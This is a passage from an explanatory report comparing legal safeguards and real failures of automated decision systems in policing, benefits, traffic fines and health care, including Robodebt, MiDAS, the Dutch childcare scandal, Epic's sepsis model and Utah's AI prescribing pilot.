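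The force would find it hard to use the exemption when it refuses a caution. The suspect will learn anyway that he is being prosecuted, and telling him that the refusal was automated would rarely prejudice the case.

Statewatch's *Law enforcement use of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a letter to ministers from rights groups and academics, objected that the bill would let police disregard the safeguards "completely". The Act as passed does not go quite that far, because a person must reconsider each exempt decision. But people may still never find out about a decision and so be unable to challenge it, which was the signatories' larger worry.

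Ministers could also change how much a reviewer has to do, because section 50D lets them specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. The intelligence services already have a lower standard, under which a decision is entirely automated only if nobody has an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. The Dutch student-grant officers who pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal would meet that standard, but they would probably fail the one for police unless ministers relaxed it.

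### Sensitive data and its substitutes

The old ban still partly applies to sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify a person. If a significant decision is based even partly on such data, police may automate it only with the person's explicit consent or if a law requires or authorises the decision. The general rules are stricter because an organisation that relies on legal authorisation must also show a substantial public interest.

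If the force's tool includes a marker for mental illness, the force could not realistically rely on consent. Under the explanatory notes, consent is not freely given if a person cannot withdraw it without a negative consequence, and a suspect who must agree to be scored or face prosecution is in that position. The force would need legal authorisation instead. The letter's signatories expect police to interpret "authorised by law" very broadly. They say seven forces have already relied on common law and a patchwork of old statutes to justify live face recognition.

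The force could also delete the marker. The restriction would no longer apply, although other inputs might carry some of the same information. The signatories give the example of postcodes, which can stand in for race and were an input to HART. Criminal records, the most common input to risk tools, are not on the list of sensitive data either. Because the restriction depends on the tool's inputs, a tool could avoid it and still discriminate in its outputs.

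### When the score is itself the decision

A police force might try to avoid the rules by having an officer sign each refusal. An EU ruling makes this harder, at least under the GDPR. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it gave only an outline. SCHUFA argued that the details were a trade secret and that the bank had made the decision.

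In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the court's observation that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The court reasoned that if producing the score did not count as a decision, the bank would be answerable for a score it could not explain, while the agency that could explain it would not be answerable. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's warning of a "lacuna in legal protection". Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

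If a company supplied the score and officers refused 196 of the 200 suspects who exceeded the threshold, the company's score could count as the decision on the court's reasoning. But as with VioGén, the 98% agreement alone would not prove that officers drew strongly on the score. The ruling also interprets the GDPR, not the Law Enforcement Directive, though the two are worded similarly. British courts may take the ruling into account but don't have to follow it. They now have their own statutory test, under which a court would probably ask what the officers did before signing.

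An earlier ruling by the same court, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), concerns how automated systems are updated. The case involved an EU directive under which police screen airline passengers against "pre-determined" criteria. The court held that this wording rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It also required a person to check every match before the authorities acted on it. EU law therefore comes close to prohibiting full automation in the wide sense for this kind of screening. The reasoning depends on the directive's wording, so it doesn't automatically extend to reoffending scores.

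### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems as well as the decisions made with them. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to the crime.

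A police force in an EU country that copied the English scheme would probably break this ban. A suspect may have admitted the offence, which is a verifiable fact, but the score predicts his next offence and no person makes an assessment. If an officer decided each case and weighed the score with other considerations, the tool would more likely fall into the Act's "high-risk" category, which is legal under certain conditions. The boundary between banned and high-risk tools is uncertain, because nearly every reoffending tool profiles people and the Act does not say how much else the assessment must include.

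The ban also applies only to AI systems, and the Act excludes software that merely runs rules written by people. A points scale whose weights officials chose by hand might therefore not be covered, even though it can go out of date just as a learned model can.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers of high-risk tools to design each tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the police force or other user of such a tool to give this job to people with the training and authority to do it. Both duties rest on the assumption that reviewers can do this job well, which Green doubts.

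Other articles deal with change over time. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its life. The force must monitor the tool in use, and must suspend it and tell the provider if it finds a serious risk. Under Article 15, providers of systems that keep learning in use must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs, as in the patrol loop. A substantial modification requires a new assessment of whether the tool meets the Act's standards, but changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not. The Act therefore allows automatic retraining if people set its limits beforehand and keep monitoring the tool.

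An exception lets police forces withhold sensitive operational data from providers, which could weaken this monitoring. If a force treats rearrest records as sensitive, the provider may lack the outcomes it needs to check calibration, and the force would have to do the check itself.

These high-risk duties do not yet bind police forces. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review. The ban in Article 5 remains in force. The EU therefore still limits what police scoring tools may decide, but has postponed most of its rules on keeping them accurate.

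The 2024 text also exempts high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An agency that wants to put off the paperwork therefore has a reason to put off a redesign, even if its tool needs one.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions, so the limits come from courts, executive guidance and the states. The best-known case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. His background report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that rated him high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

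Loomis argued that this denied him due process, because the company kept its method secret and the scores described groups of people instead of him. The court ruled against him, finding that he could check his own answers and the public records behind the scores, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it held that judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. On this reasoning, a Wisconsin court could not automate a sentence.

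The court also required a written warning in every background report that contains COMPAS scores. The warning must state that the method is secret, that the scores rest on group data, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders too high. It must also state that nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and that such tools need constant monitoring and updating as populations change. The court thus recognised drift, but it required only a warning and did not order the state to measure how inaccurate the scores were.

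The main guidance for federal agencies is an April 2025 White House memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It defines an AI system as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. A system can therefore be high-impact even when an official makes the final decision, which brings the definition closer to the SCHUFA ruling than to the British test. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their effects, train staff, ensure that people can intervene, and offer a way to appeal. They must also monitor the systems for changes in performance, data and setting. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements, after which they had to stop using any system that fell short unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

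The memorandum does not bind city police or county courts, which handle most criminal cases. State laws cover some of the gap:

- Virginia has required human involvement in criminal justice decisions, including those about prosecution and sentencing, since July 2025.
- Idaho requires the data and records behind pretrial risk tools to be open to the public, and lets defendants see how a tool calculated their own scores.
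- California requires pretrial agencies to validate their risk tools at least every three years and to test them for bias by race and gender.

A Virginia police force could not copy the automatic refusal if the refusal counts as a decision about prosecution. The pretrial laws in Idaho and California would not apply to a force there, because it would be deciding whether to prosecute, not whether to release someone before trial.

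### When the score goes out of date

Laws that protect individual suspects may do nothing about a tool that has become wrong for all suspects. The table distinguishes between protections for individuals and rules that address the tool itself.

| Rule | The single decision | The tool's continuing validity |
|---|---|---|
| UK, sections 50A to 50D | Yes | No |
| EU, Article 11 of the Directive | Yes | No |
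| EU, AI Act ban on prediction from profiling | Yes | No |
| EU, AI Act high-risk duties (from December 2027) | Yes | Yes |
| Wisconsin, *Loomis* | Yes | Only a warning |
| US memorandum on high-impact AI | Yes | Yes |
| Virginia | Yes | No |
| California's pretrial law | No | Yes |

Suppose that reoffending falls after the English force adopts its tool, so that suspects who score 60% now have a 40% risk. The force still refuses 200 people a year, including many whose risk is now low enough that it would not have refused them when it adopted the tool. If one in ten asks for human intervention, officers review 20 cases one at a time, which is unlikely to reveal that the tool now overstates risk across the whole scale. The force can obey sections 50A to 50D in all 200 cases without comparing its scores with what suspects went on to do.

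Other British duties might require that comparison. Public authorities must consider how their work affects people of different races and sexes. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to check its face-recognition software for bias. The duty continues over time, so a single check at the start would not be enough. However, it concerns differences between groups, so using a score that was 20 points too high for everyone might not breach it. Data protection law also requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing, and a careful force would repeat the assessment when conditions change.

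The government's other measures are mostly voluntary or unfinished. Katz notes that every chief constable has signed a covenant under which officers must not accept AI outputs uncritically. He also describes a planned public register that will name an accountable officer for each tool and list its purpose, risks and mitigations. That officer would be the obvious person to order a yearly check of the tool's scores against outcomes, but Katz does not mention publishing the results of any such check.

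A planned code of practice could be more specific. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to write one on AI and automated decisions, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. It will cover police as well as other organisations, but its guidance will be non-binding (Beyond the Vote, 2026). Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still describes the code as forthcoming. If the regulator used it to tell forces to validate their tools every three years, as California does for pretrial release, the English force would have to look for the 20-point error. A force that refused 200 people a year could still make up to 600 refusals on the wrong scale between checks.

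## Benefits, tax and traffic fines compared with policing

A driver who gets a speeding fine either was speeding or was not, and nobody has to follow her for two years to find out. That makes the fine much easier to automate than the English force's forecast of reoffending. Five questions help to explain why some public decisions can run almost without people and others cannot:

1. Is the decision a rule applied to a recorded fact, or a forecast?
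2. Does the target stay stable?
3. Does the agency see the outcome soon, and for everyone?
4. Can the agency reverse an error cheaply?
5. Who can change the rule, and how fast does the system follow?

Durham's HART tool does badly on most of them. Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, explain that it used 34 facts about an arrested person to forecast whether they would offend in the next two years. It was trained on custody records for the five years to the end of 2012. The police had to wait two years to check any forecast, and could not check it properly if the person spent those years in prison. If the law or policing changed, the police needed new records before they could rebuild the model.

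Fines, taxes and benefits usually depend on something that has already happened, such as how fast someone drove or how much they earned in a month. But the record can differ from the fact that matters in law, and most of the failures described below began with such a difference.

### Speeding cameras in England

When a camera in England catches a speeding car, the evidence goes to the local police, who examine it and decide what to do, according to the government's guidance, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*. Dorset Police list the possible outcomes for drivers who get a notice of intended prosecution as a course, the offer of a fixed penalty, or court. The outcome depends largely on the driver's speed. Where the limit is 40 mph, Kent Police offer a course for speeds from 46 to 53 mph, use fixed penalties up to 65 mph, and issue a summons from 67 mph. A driver who disputes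 the offence can refuse the offer and have a magistrates' court decide.

Police in England and Wales detected 2,536,194 speeding offences in 2024, according to official figures reported in Bodyshop Magazine's *Speeding offences up nine per cent in a year*. Of all the motoring offences in those figures, about half led to a course, 37% to a fixed penalty and 12% to court (Visavadia, 2026, *Motorists slapped with millions of fines*). The statistics, from the Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2026), exclude London's Metropolitan Police and 490,272 cancelled cases. Police cancel cases not only for errors but also for other reasons, such as when the vehicle was an ambulance on an emergency call, so the number of cancellations can't be used as an error rate.

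Speed cameras apply the rule evenly, whatever the circumstances. The NPCC's national police guidance, *Speed enforcement and disposal guidance*, allows for a summons at a fairly low speed near a school at certain times of day, but only words of advice for the same speed in the middle of the night. It notes that cameras, which detect most speeding, take no account of mitigating factors.

A permanent change in a speed limit is easy to handle. If a council lowers a limit from 40 to 30 mph, the speed at which Kent Police offer a course falls from 46 to 35 mph, and nobody has to collect outcomes or retrain a model. Variable limits on motorways are harder, because they can change several times in an hour and the camera's threshold has to change with the sign.

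On some English roads, the camera did not always switch to the new limit as soon as the sign changed. Suppose the sign rises from 40 to 50 mph and a driver speeds up to 50. If the camera is still enforcing the 40 mph limit that expired seconds earlier, it records her as speeding, as Irwin Mitchell's *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* (2025) explains. At Kent's thresholds she would be offered a speed awareness course, although she had obeyed the sign.

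In the December 2025 ministerial statement *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, Lightwood reported about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021, out of roughly 6 million on the affected cameras. That is about 0.04%, and not every activation led to a penalty. The rate covers only one known fault and excludes any errors that nobody has looked for.

Checking photographs one at a time is very unlikely to reveal such a rare fault. It affected 154 cameras in 22 police areas, according to Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas* (2026), an account of the independent review. That works out at about 17 wrong activations per camera in more than four years. An officer would have seen a real car and a real speed next to an out-of-date limit. The reviewer stressed that police rely on the data they receive. The fault was discovered because a member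 of the public had dashcam footage showing the mismatch, and the reviewer thought it could otherwise have stayed hidden.

Avon and Somerset police alerted National Highways, the government company that runs the roads and cameras, to the fault in January 2025. The company did not tell the transport department until September. The Department for Transport's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026) confirms that the company did not stop the flow of variable speed data to police until 17 October. Police chiefs then told the affected forces to cancel all prosecutions in progress, whether or not the fault had played a part. Irwin Mitchell reports that more than 36,000 drivers had courses cancelled, about 14 for every known wrong activation. Drivers who had paid wrongful fines got refunds, and police were to remove points from their licences. Individual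 fines were easy to reverse, but the loss of confidence in the cameras did far more harm.

The repair also took longer than such a simple rule would suggest. The Home Office, which approves speed cameras for use as evidence, had agreed a solution by December 2025, but further testing then found another possible problem. In November 2026 the Home Office revoked the system's approval because nobody could fix the faults in a reasonable time, according to Primary Ignition's *Home Office revokes type approval for HADECS3X cameras after 2,650 wrongful activations* (2026). The cameras also had a programmed delay of 17.33 seconds after a sign changed, which may have let some speeding drivers escape, according to Auto Express' *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined*. A car at 60 mph covers about 465 metres in that time. When a limit falls, a shorter delay would catch more of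 these drivers but also more who had not had time to slow down, so someone has to choose between those errors even though the cameras make no forecasts.

The Netherlands has automated more of the process. *Overtredingen 2025 Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften* (2026), from the Dutch collection agency CJIB, reports 7,570,861 traffic fines in 2025, 92% of which followed from a number plate rather than a police stop. The vehicle's owner is liable if police have not identified the driver. An owner can appeal to a prosecutor, then to a district court, and finally to an appeal court, according to a paper in the online archive of Dutch political documents called 1848. A government letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, reports that 82.2% of fines are paid after the first notice. This is weak evidence that the fines are correct, because the average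 speeding fine was €79.99, and many people would probably pay that much to avoid an appeal even if they thought the camera was wrong.

### Payments that software decides

Automatic payments can also reach millions of people. Most British pensioners who qualify for a Winter Fuel Payment, usually £200 or £300 per household, get it without making a claim. The Department for Work and Pensions already has the facts it needs, such as their ages.

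Ministers have since changed the rule twice. In 2024 they limited the payment to people on Pension Credit and a few other benefits, and the department estimated that recipients in England and Wales would fall from 10.8 million to 1.5 million. In 2025 they restored it for nearly all pensioners there, but the tax authority now takes it back from those with incomes above £35,000. Each change took effect by the following winter, sooner than a learned score could have been adapted to it.

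The 2024 rule had a different weakness. Ministers wanted to protect poor pensioners, but the software identified them by whether they received Pension Credit. The department estimated that up to 880,000 eligible households were not claiming it, so the software could apply the rule correctly and still miss all of them.

Automated payments also work better when the facts behind them rarely change. In the year to March 2025, the department estimated that it had overpaid 0.1% of State Pension spending and 9.7% of spending on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. A pension depends mostly on age and past contributions, while Universal Credit depends on earnings, savings and who lives in the household. These can change every month, and claimants report some of them themselves. Software does most of the arithmetic for both benefits, so the difference is probably mainly due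 to the facts it receives.

Even an accurate record can lead to a wrong decision if the rule uses the wrong dates. Danielle Johnson, a school caterer, was paid on the last working day of each month. Her employer's pay reports fed directly into the Universal Credit calculation, and when a weekend moved her payday, two months' wages could fall into one assessment period. The software then cut her benefit as if her income had doubled. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the government had acted irrationally by leaving this problem unsolved, and new regulations that November let officials move a wage payment to a different period.

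German tax law provides better for unusual cases. Since 2017, tax offices have been able to issue assessments with no official involved, but an official must review the return if the taxpayer uses a designated text box to explain something the form does not cover. A risk filter selects other returns for checking. The law also requires officials to check a sufficient number of returns chosen at random and to review the filter regularly. The random checks reveal errors in returns that the filter would have let through and, unlike releasing defendants at random, put nobody in danger.

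### How Robodebt made debts out of correct records

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a rule to records of annual income, but benefits there depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, the government spread the income in people's tax records evenly over fortnights and compared the result with the earnings they had reported at the time. If someone could not explain the difference, the government treated it as an overpayment.

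Suppose a woman is out of work for the first half of a year and receives a benefit of A$550 a fortnight. She then finds a job at A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. In a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. She earns A$26,000 over the year, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average.

| Each of the first 13 fortnights | True earnings | Averaged earnings |
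|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$550 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$5,850, although she reported everything correctly and the tax record is also correct. Averaging gives the true figure only for people whose earnings are steady, and the earnings of people who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year are not steady.

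Before Robodebt, officials could ask employers for missing fortnightly pay figures. Under the scheme, recipients had to find these themselves, sometimes by tracking down payslips from several years earlier. If they failed, the government could bill them for a debt it had not proved.

The Federal Court recorded in 2021 that the government had unlawfully raised about A$1.76 billion in debts against some 433,000 people. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that lawyers in the social services department had warned as early as 2014 that the method did not comply with the law. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

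An agency could have exposed the error by obtaining the real payslips for a few hundred cases and counting how many of the debts were genuine, without waiting to see how anyone behaved in future.

### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency automated fraud accusations as well as calculations. From October 2013 to August 2015, its MiDAS software compared claimants' reports with employers' reports and sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire when the two disagreed. People who did not answer within ten days, or who chose certain answers, could be found guilty of fraud without anyone looking at their case. Many had stopped claiming long before and no longer checked the online account that held the questionnaire. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, plus interest, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds.

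Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS had no record of intent. It had only a mismatch, which might be a payroll mistake, and often a failure to reply, which might only mean that the person had not seen the message.

The state later reviewed the cases and found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made by software alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 findings in which staff had taken some part. The difference suggests that staff caught many errors, but they may have handled different kinds of case, so it does not measure exactly how much they helped. An error rate of 44% is also too high for their involvement to count as much of a safeguard. The agency had reportedly shed about a third of its workforce when the system came in, which left fewer people to answer those it accused. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed victims to seek damages, and the state agreed to a US$20 million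 settlement.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a machine-learning model helped to choose whom to investigate, but officials made the decisions that ruined families. From 2013 to 2019, the tax administration used the model to rate benefit applications by their risk of error, and staff checked those with the highest scores. The model took into account whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority ruled discriminatory in 2020.

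The model probably had the same weakness as patrol software, because staff found errors mostly where it sent them. However, a parent the model selected might have lost little if the recovery rules had been reasonable.

For years the authority followed an "all or nothing" reading of the law, under which a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of childcare costs had to repay the entire benefit. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, and a parent receives €10,000 in benefit and must pay the other €2,000 herself. If she can prove she paid only €1,500 of her share, she would owe about €417 under a proportional reduction, but the authority's reading required her to repay the full €10,000. The authority also often labelled parents as deliberately at fault, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.

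The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this reading until 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost. In its 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned in January 2021. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

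### When the law changed and the software did not

None of these three failures is good evidence that systems go wrong because society changes. Robodebt and MiDAS would have made the same errors on their first day, since Australians' earnings did not become more irregular afterwards and Michigan's claimants did not become harder to reach. Dutch politicians did demand tougher action after a large fraud in 2013, but the law was already being read harshly before then.

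A later Australian failure did result from a change in the law. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, can suspend, reduce or cancel the payments of job seekers who do not complete required activities. In April 2022, a new law required officials to use discretion and consider a person's circumstances before reducing or cancelling a payment. Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers benefits* explains that the software kept cancelling payments as soon as an officer recorded a failure to comply.

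An automated system cancelled the income support payments of 964 people under one section of Australia's social security law before July 2024, according to Shepparton News. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* counts another 45 job seekers whose payments were automatically cancelled under a different section of the same Act. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework* gives the main finding, that the agencies' cancellations under the first section were unlawful. These people were already poor, and the Ombudsman notes that many such job seekers have other vulnerabilities. Some had to produce detailed historical documents to get their money back.

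| System | Changing conditions | Wrong rule | Too few staff, or staff who did not judge | Weak appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No | Yes, from the start | Yes | Yes |
| MiDAS | No | Yes, from the start | Yes | Yes |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Not the main cause | Yes, in recovery | Staff decided, but harshly | Yes, until 2019 |
| Targeted Compliance Framework | Yes, the law changed | Yes, from April 2022 | Yes | Partly |

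Software can apply a new law at once only if the law sets a fixed rule. Programmers could not write code for "consider this person's circumstances", so the department needed to stop the automatic cancellation and give the case to a person. That alone would not have been enough, because the Ombudsman found that officers had not treated cancellation as discretionary either.

DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* describes how the department ordered a legal review and an independent check of the software. The department also paused decisions to cut or cancel payments, and has told a Senate committee that it needs an extended period to make the system lawful again. A pause is realistic here because the downside is that some people keep a payment they might have lost. By contrast, a court that stopped making detention decisions would have to release everyone or hold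 everyone.

These cases also show that evidence from benefits systems is of limited use for policing. Rystrøm and colleagues warn researchers against motivating a study with one kind of system and then examining another. People often cite Robodebt as a warning about artificial intelligence, although it used simple division. Robodebt is a reason to test rules before use and to keep appeals open, but the claim that risk scores go out of date needs evidence about risk scores, such as the Chicago study.

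But simple rules can still be unfair. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that denies a benefit to anyone continuously unemployed for more than six months, which could disadvantage women on maternity leave. Monitoring would have to include results for different groups, as it does for PATTERN.

### New laws on automated benefits

Recent laws differ on automated decisions, and Britain has made them easier. The data protection reform that lifted the general ban for police also lifted it for benefits agencies in February 2026, with similar safeguards. An agency could now automatically refuse a payment because a person's recorded savings are too high. But disability benefit decisions depend on health data, for which the older restriction mostly remains.

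A second British law, the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025, gives the government more records by letting it require banks to identify accounts that receive certain benefits and appear to break the rules, for example because they hold more than the £16,000 savings limit for Universal Credit. Ministers have promised that staff will make the decisions. Those staff will need to investigate, because some of the money in an account may belong to someone other than the claimant. If a claimant's account holds £20,000 but £6,000 of it belongs to his mother, his own savings are £14,000 and he may still be entitled to the benefit. Officials who assume that the whole balance is his and leave him to prove otherwise would be repeating part of Robodebt, although with better data.

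Australia has moved slowly towards more human judgement. A law of April 2022 already required officials to use discretion before cancelling a job seeker's payment. The Royal Commission then recommended a legal framework for automated decisions across government, which would require clear explanations for the people affected and create a body with power to audit the systems. The government accepted this and began consulting on a framework in late 2024. Such a body could have checked the cancellation software against the 2022 law in the week the law took effect, but without one the unlawful cancellations continued for more than two years.

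## Health care, child protection and transport compared with policing

Benefit agencies mostly apply rules to facts already on record. A hospital monitoring patients for sepsis has to act on a forecast of who will fall ill, much as a court deciding bail has to act on a forecast of who will appear for trial. If hospitals can keep their forecasts accurate with little human work, police and courts might be able to do the same.

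### How a sepsis model lost accuracy

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Outside tests found AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

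One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score could rise after the doctor had acted and add no new information. Antibiotic orders also depend on local practice. If a hospital starts giving antibiotics more freely, an order becomes weaker evidence of infection than it was in the training data.

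A change in the patients can make a model fail more suddenly. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts because the pandemic had changed its patients so much that the model was raising false alarms. Finlayson and colleagues described the case in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2021. The hospital noticed the problem within weeks because its staff were receiving the alarms, but a court would have no such obvious sign that its scores had become too high.

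Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital system can fit to data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. Its AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Together, the local tuning and the new design clearly helped, but the study cannot separate their effects.

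Hospitals still have to set their own alarm threshold for the new version. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alarm at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. Even with the right threshold, only 13% of the patients flagged in Michigan developed sepsis, and 26% at the best site. Health care organisations have also been slow to replace the old version. Epic reported that by August 2025, 95 organisations used the new version, but more than 100 still used the original.

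Hospitals learn outcomes much sooner than prisons do. Emory recorded 1,880 sepsis cases in two months, while the invented prison tool needed about four years to collect 530 outcomes. But a hospital's outcomes are less objective than they look. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a body fluid culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs were failing. They could not count anyone whose infection was never treated, just as arrest records leave out crimes that police never find. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, which can turn the patient into a counted case and make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed level after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small.

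Changing the definition of the outcome can make a model look better or worse without any change in the patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The AUC was 0.89 under the definition used to train the model, which gave 5,832 cases, and 0.94 under the definition behind US hospital quality reports, which gave 2,366. A hospital that switched from the first definition to the second would seem to have more than halved its sepsis cases and improved its model.

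In this test the model ran silently, so doctors never saw the scores and could not react to them. The model had been trained on patients from the year before, and the researchers found no drift over almost six months, which is reassuring, but the test was short. A court could test a new risk tool in the same way. This would keep the tool from influencing outcomes, but the court would still not learn how the people whom judges detained would have behaved if released.

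### What a device maker may change without new approval

A maker that retrains a regulated medical device may have to ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval again. Since December 2022, the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4* has let makers submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. If the FDA accepts the plan, later changes that follow it need no new application. The device must be safe and effective without any of the changes.

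The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says a plan should describe the planned changes and the methods for developing, testing and introducing each one, and assess their benefits and risks. The methods section covers data, retraining, evaluation and update procedures. A plan can allow automatic updates and let a device change at one hospital but not at others, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains. But the device has to keep its intended use, and a change outside the plan generally needs a new submission. The FDA also recommends limiting the number of changes in a plan (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025).

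One example is Fibresolve, a lung-scan tool that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. Its maker used the plan to add a second model that analyses age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study co-written by the maker's staff, compared the old and new versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom had been in the training data.

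Of the 83 patients with the disease, the old version found 34 and the new one 37. The plan required evidence that the new version was not worse by 10 percentage points or more. The share of cases found rose by an estimated 3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, so the new version passed. It also passed on the share of patients with other lung diseases whom it correctly ruled out. The study does not show that the new version is better, since a difference of three patients could easily be due to chance.

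This test also could not have detected drift, because its 300 patients came from registries and trials that collected cases between 2005 and 2018. A comparison on past cases can show that an update has done no harm, but the maker needs current cases to find out whether today's patients are different.

Most makers have not used the option. The FDA authorised 168 AI devices in 2024, and 28 of them had a change plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

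### Diagnosis and prescribing without a clinician

Software already makes some diagnoses without a doctor. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. Trained staff photograph both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months. No clinician interprets the images. The authorisation was based on a trial that enrolled 900 patients at primary care sites. The software detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly gave a negative result to about 90% of the rest. The FDA has since cleared rival products.

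The software makes one decision about one disease, and only for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Its task is easier than a risk score's because the damage is already in the eye when the camera takes the picture. A specialist can therefore check the answer the same week, both for patients the software cleared and for those it referred. A needless referral wastes an appointment. A missed case is more serious, but the next screening is another chance to find it.

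Automated prescribing is still limited. In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system can renew a drug only for 30, 60 or 90 days, and only if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes safeguards that include doctors' review of the first 250 patients and a procedure for escalating cases. It also explains that the company is protected from the state's laws on unprofessional conduct in return for keeping to its contract. The agreement runs for 12 months, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*.

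After five months, doctors were still checking the recommendations of Doctronic's AI prescription renewal system in Utah. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Of every 1,000 requests, the AI therefore recommended renewing 720, and doctors disagreed with about 65 of those renewals, which patients would have received without the review. Some of the disagreements may have been harmless, but the reviewers worked for Doctronic, which has an interest in a high agreement rate. The state has started an independent review.

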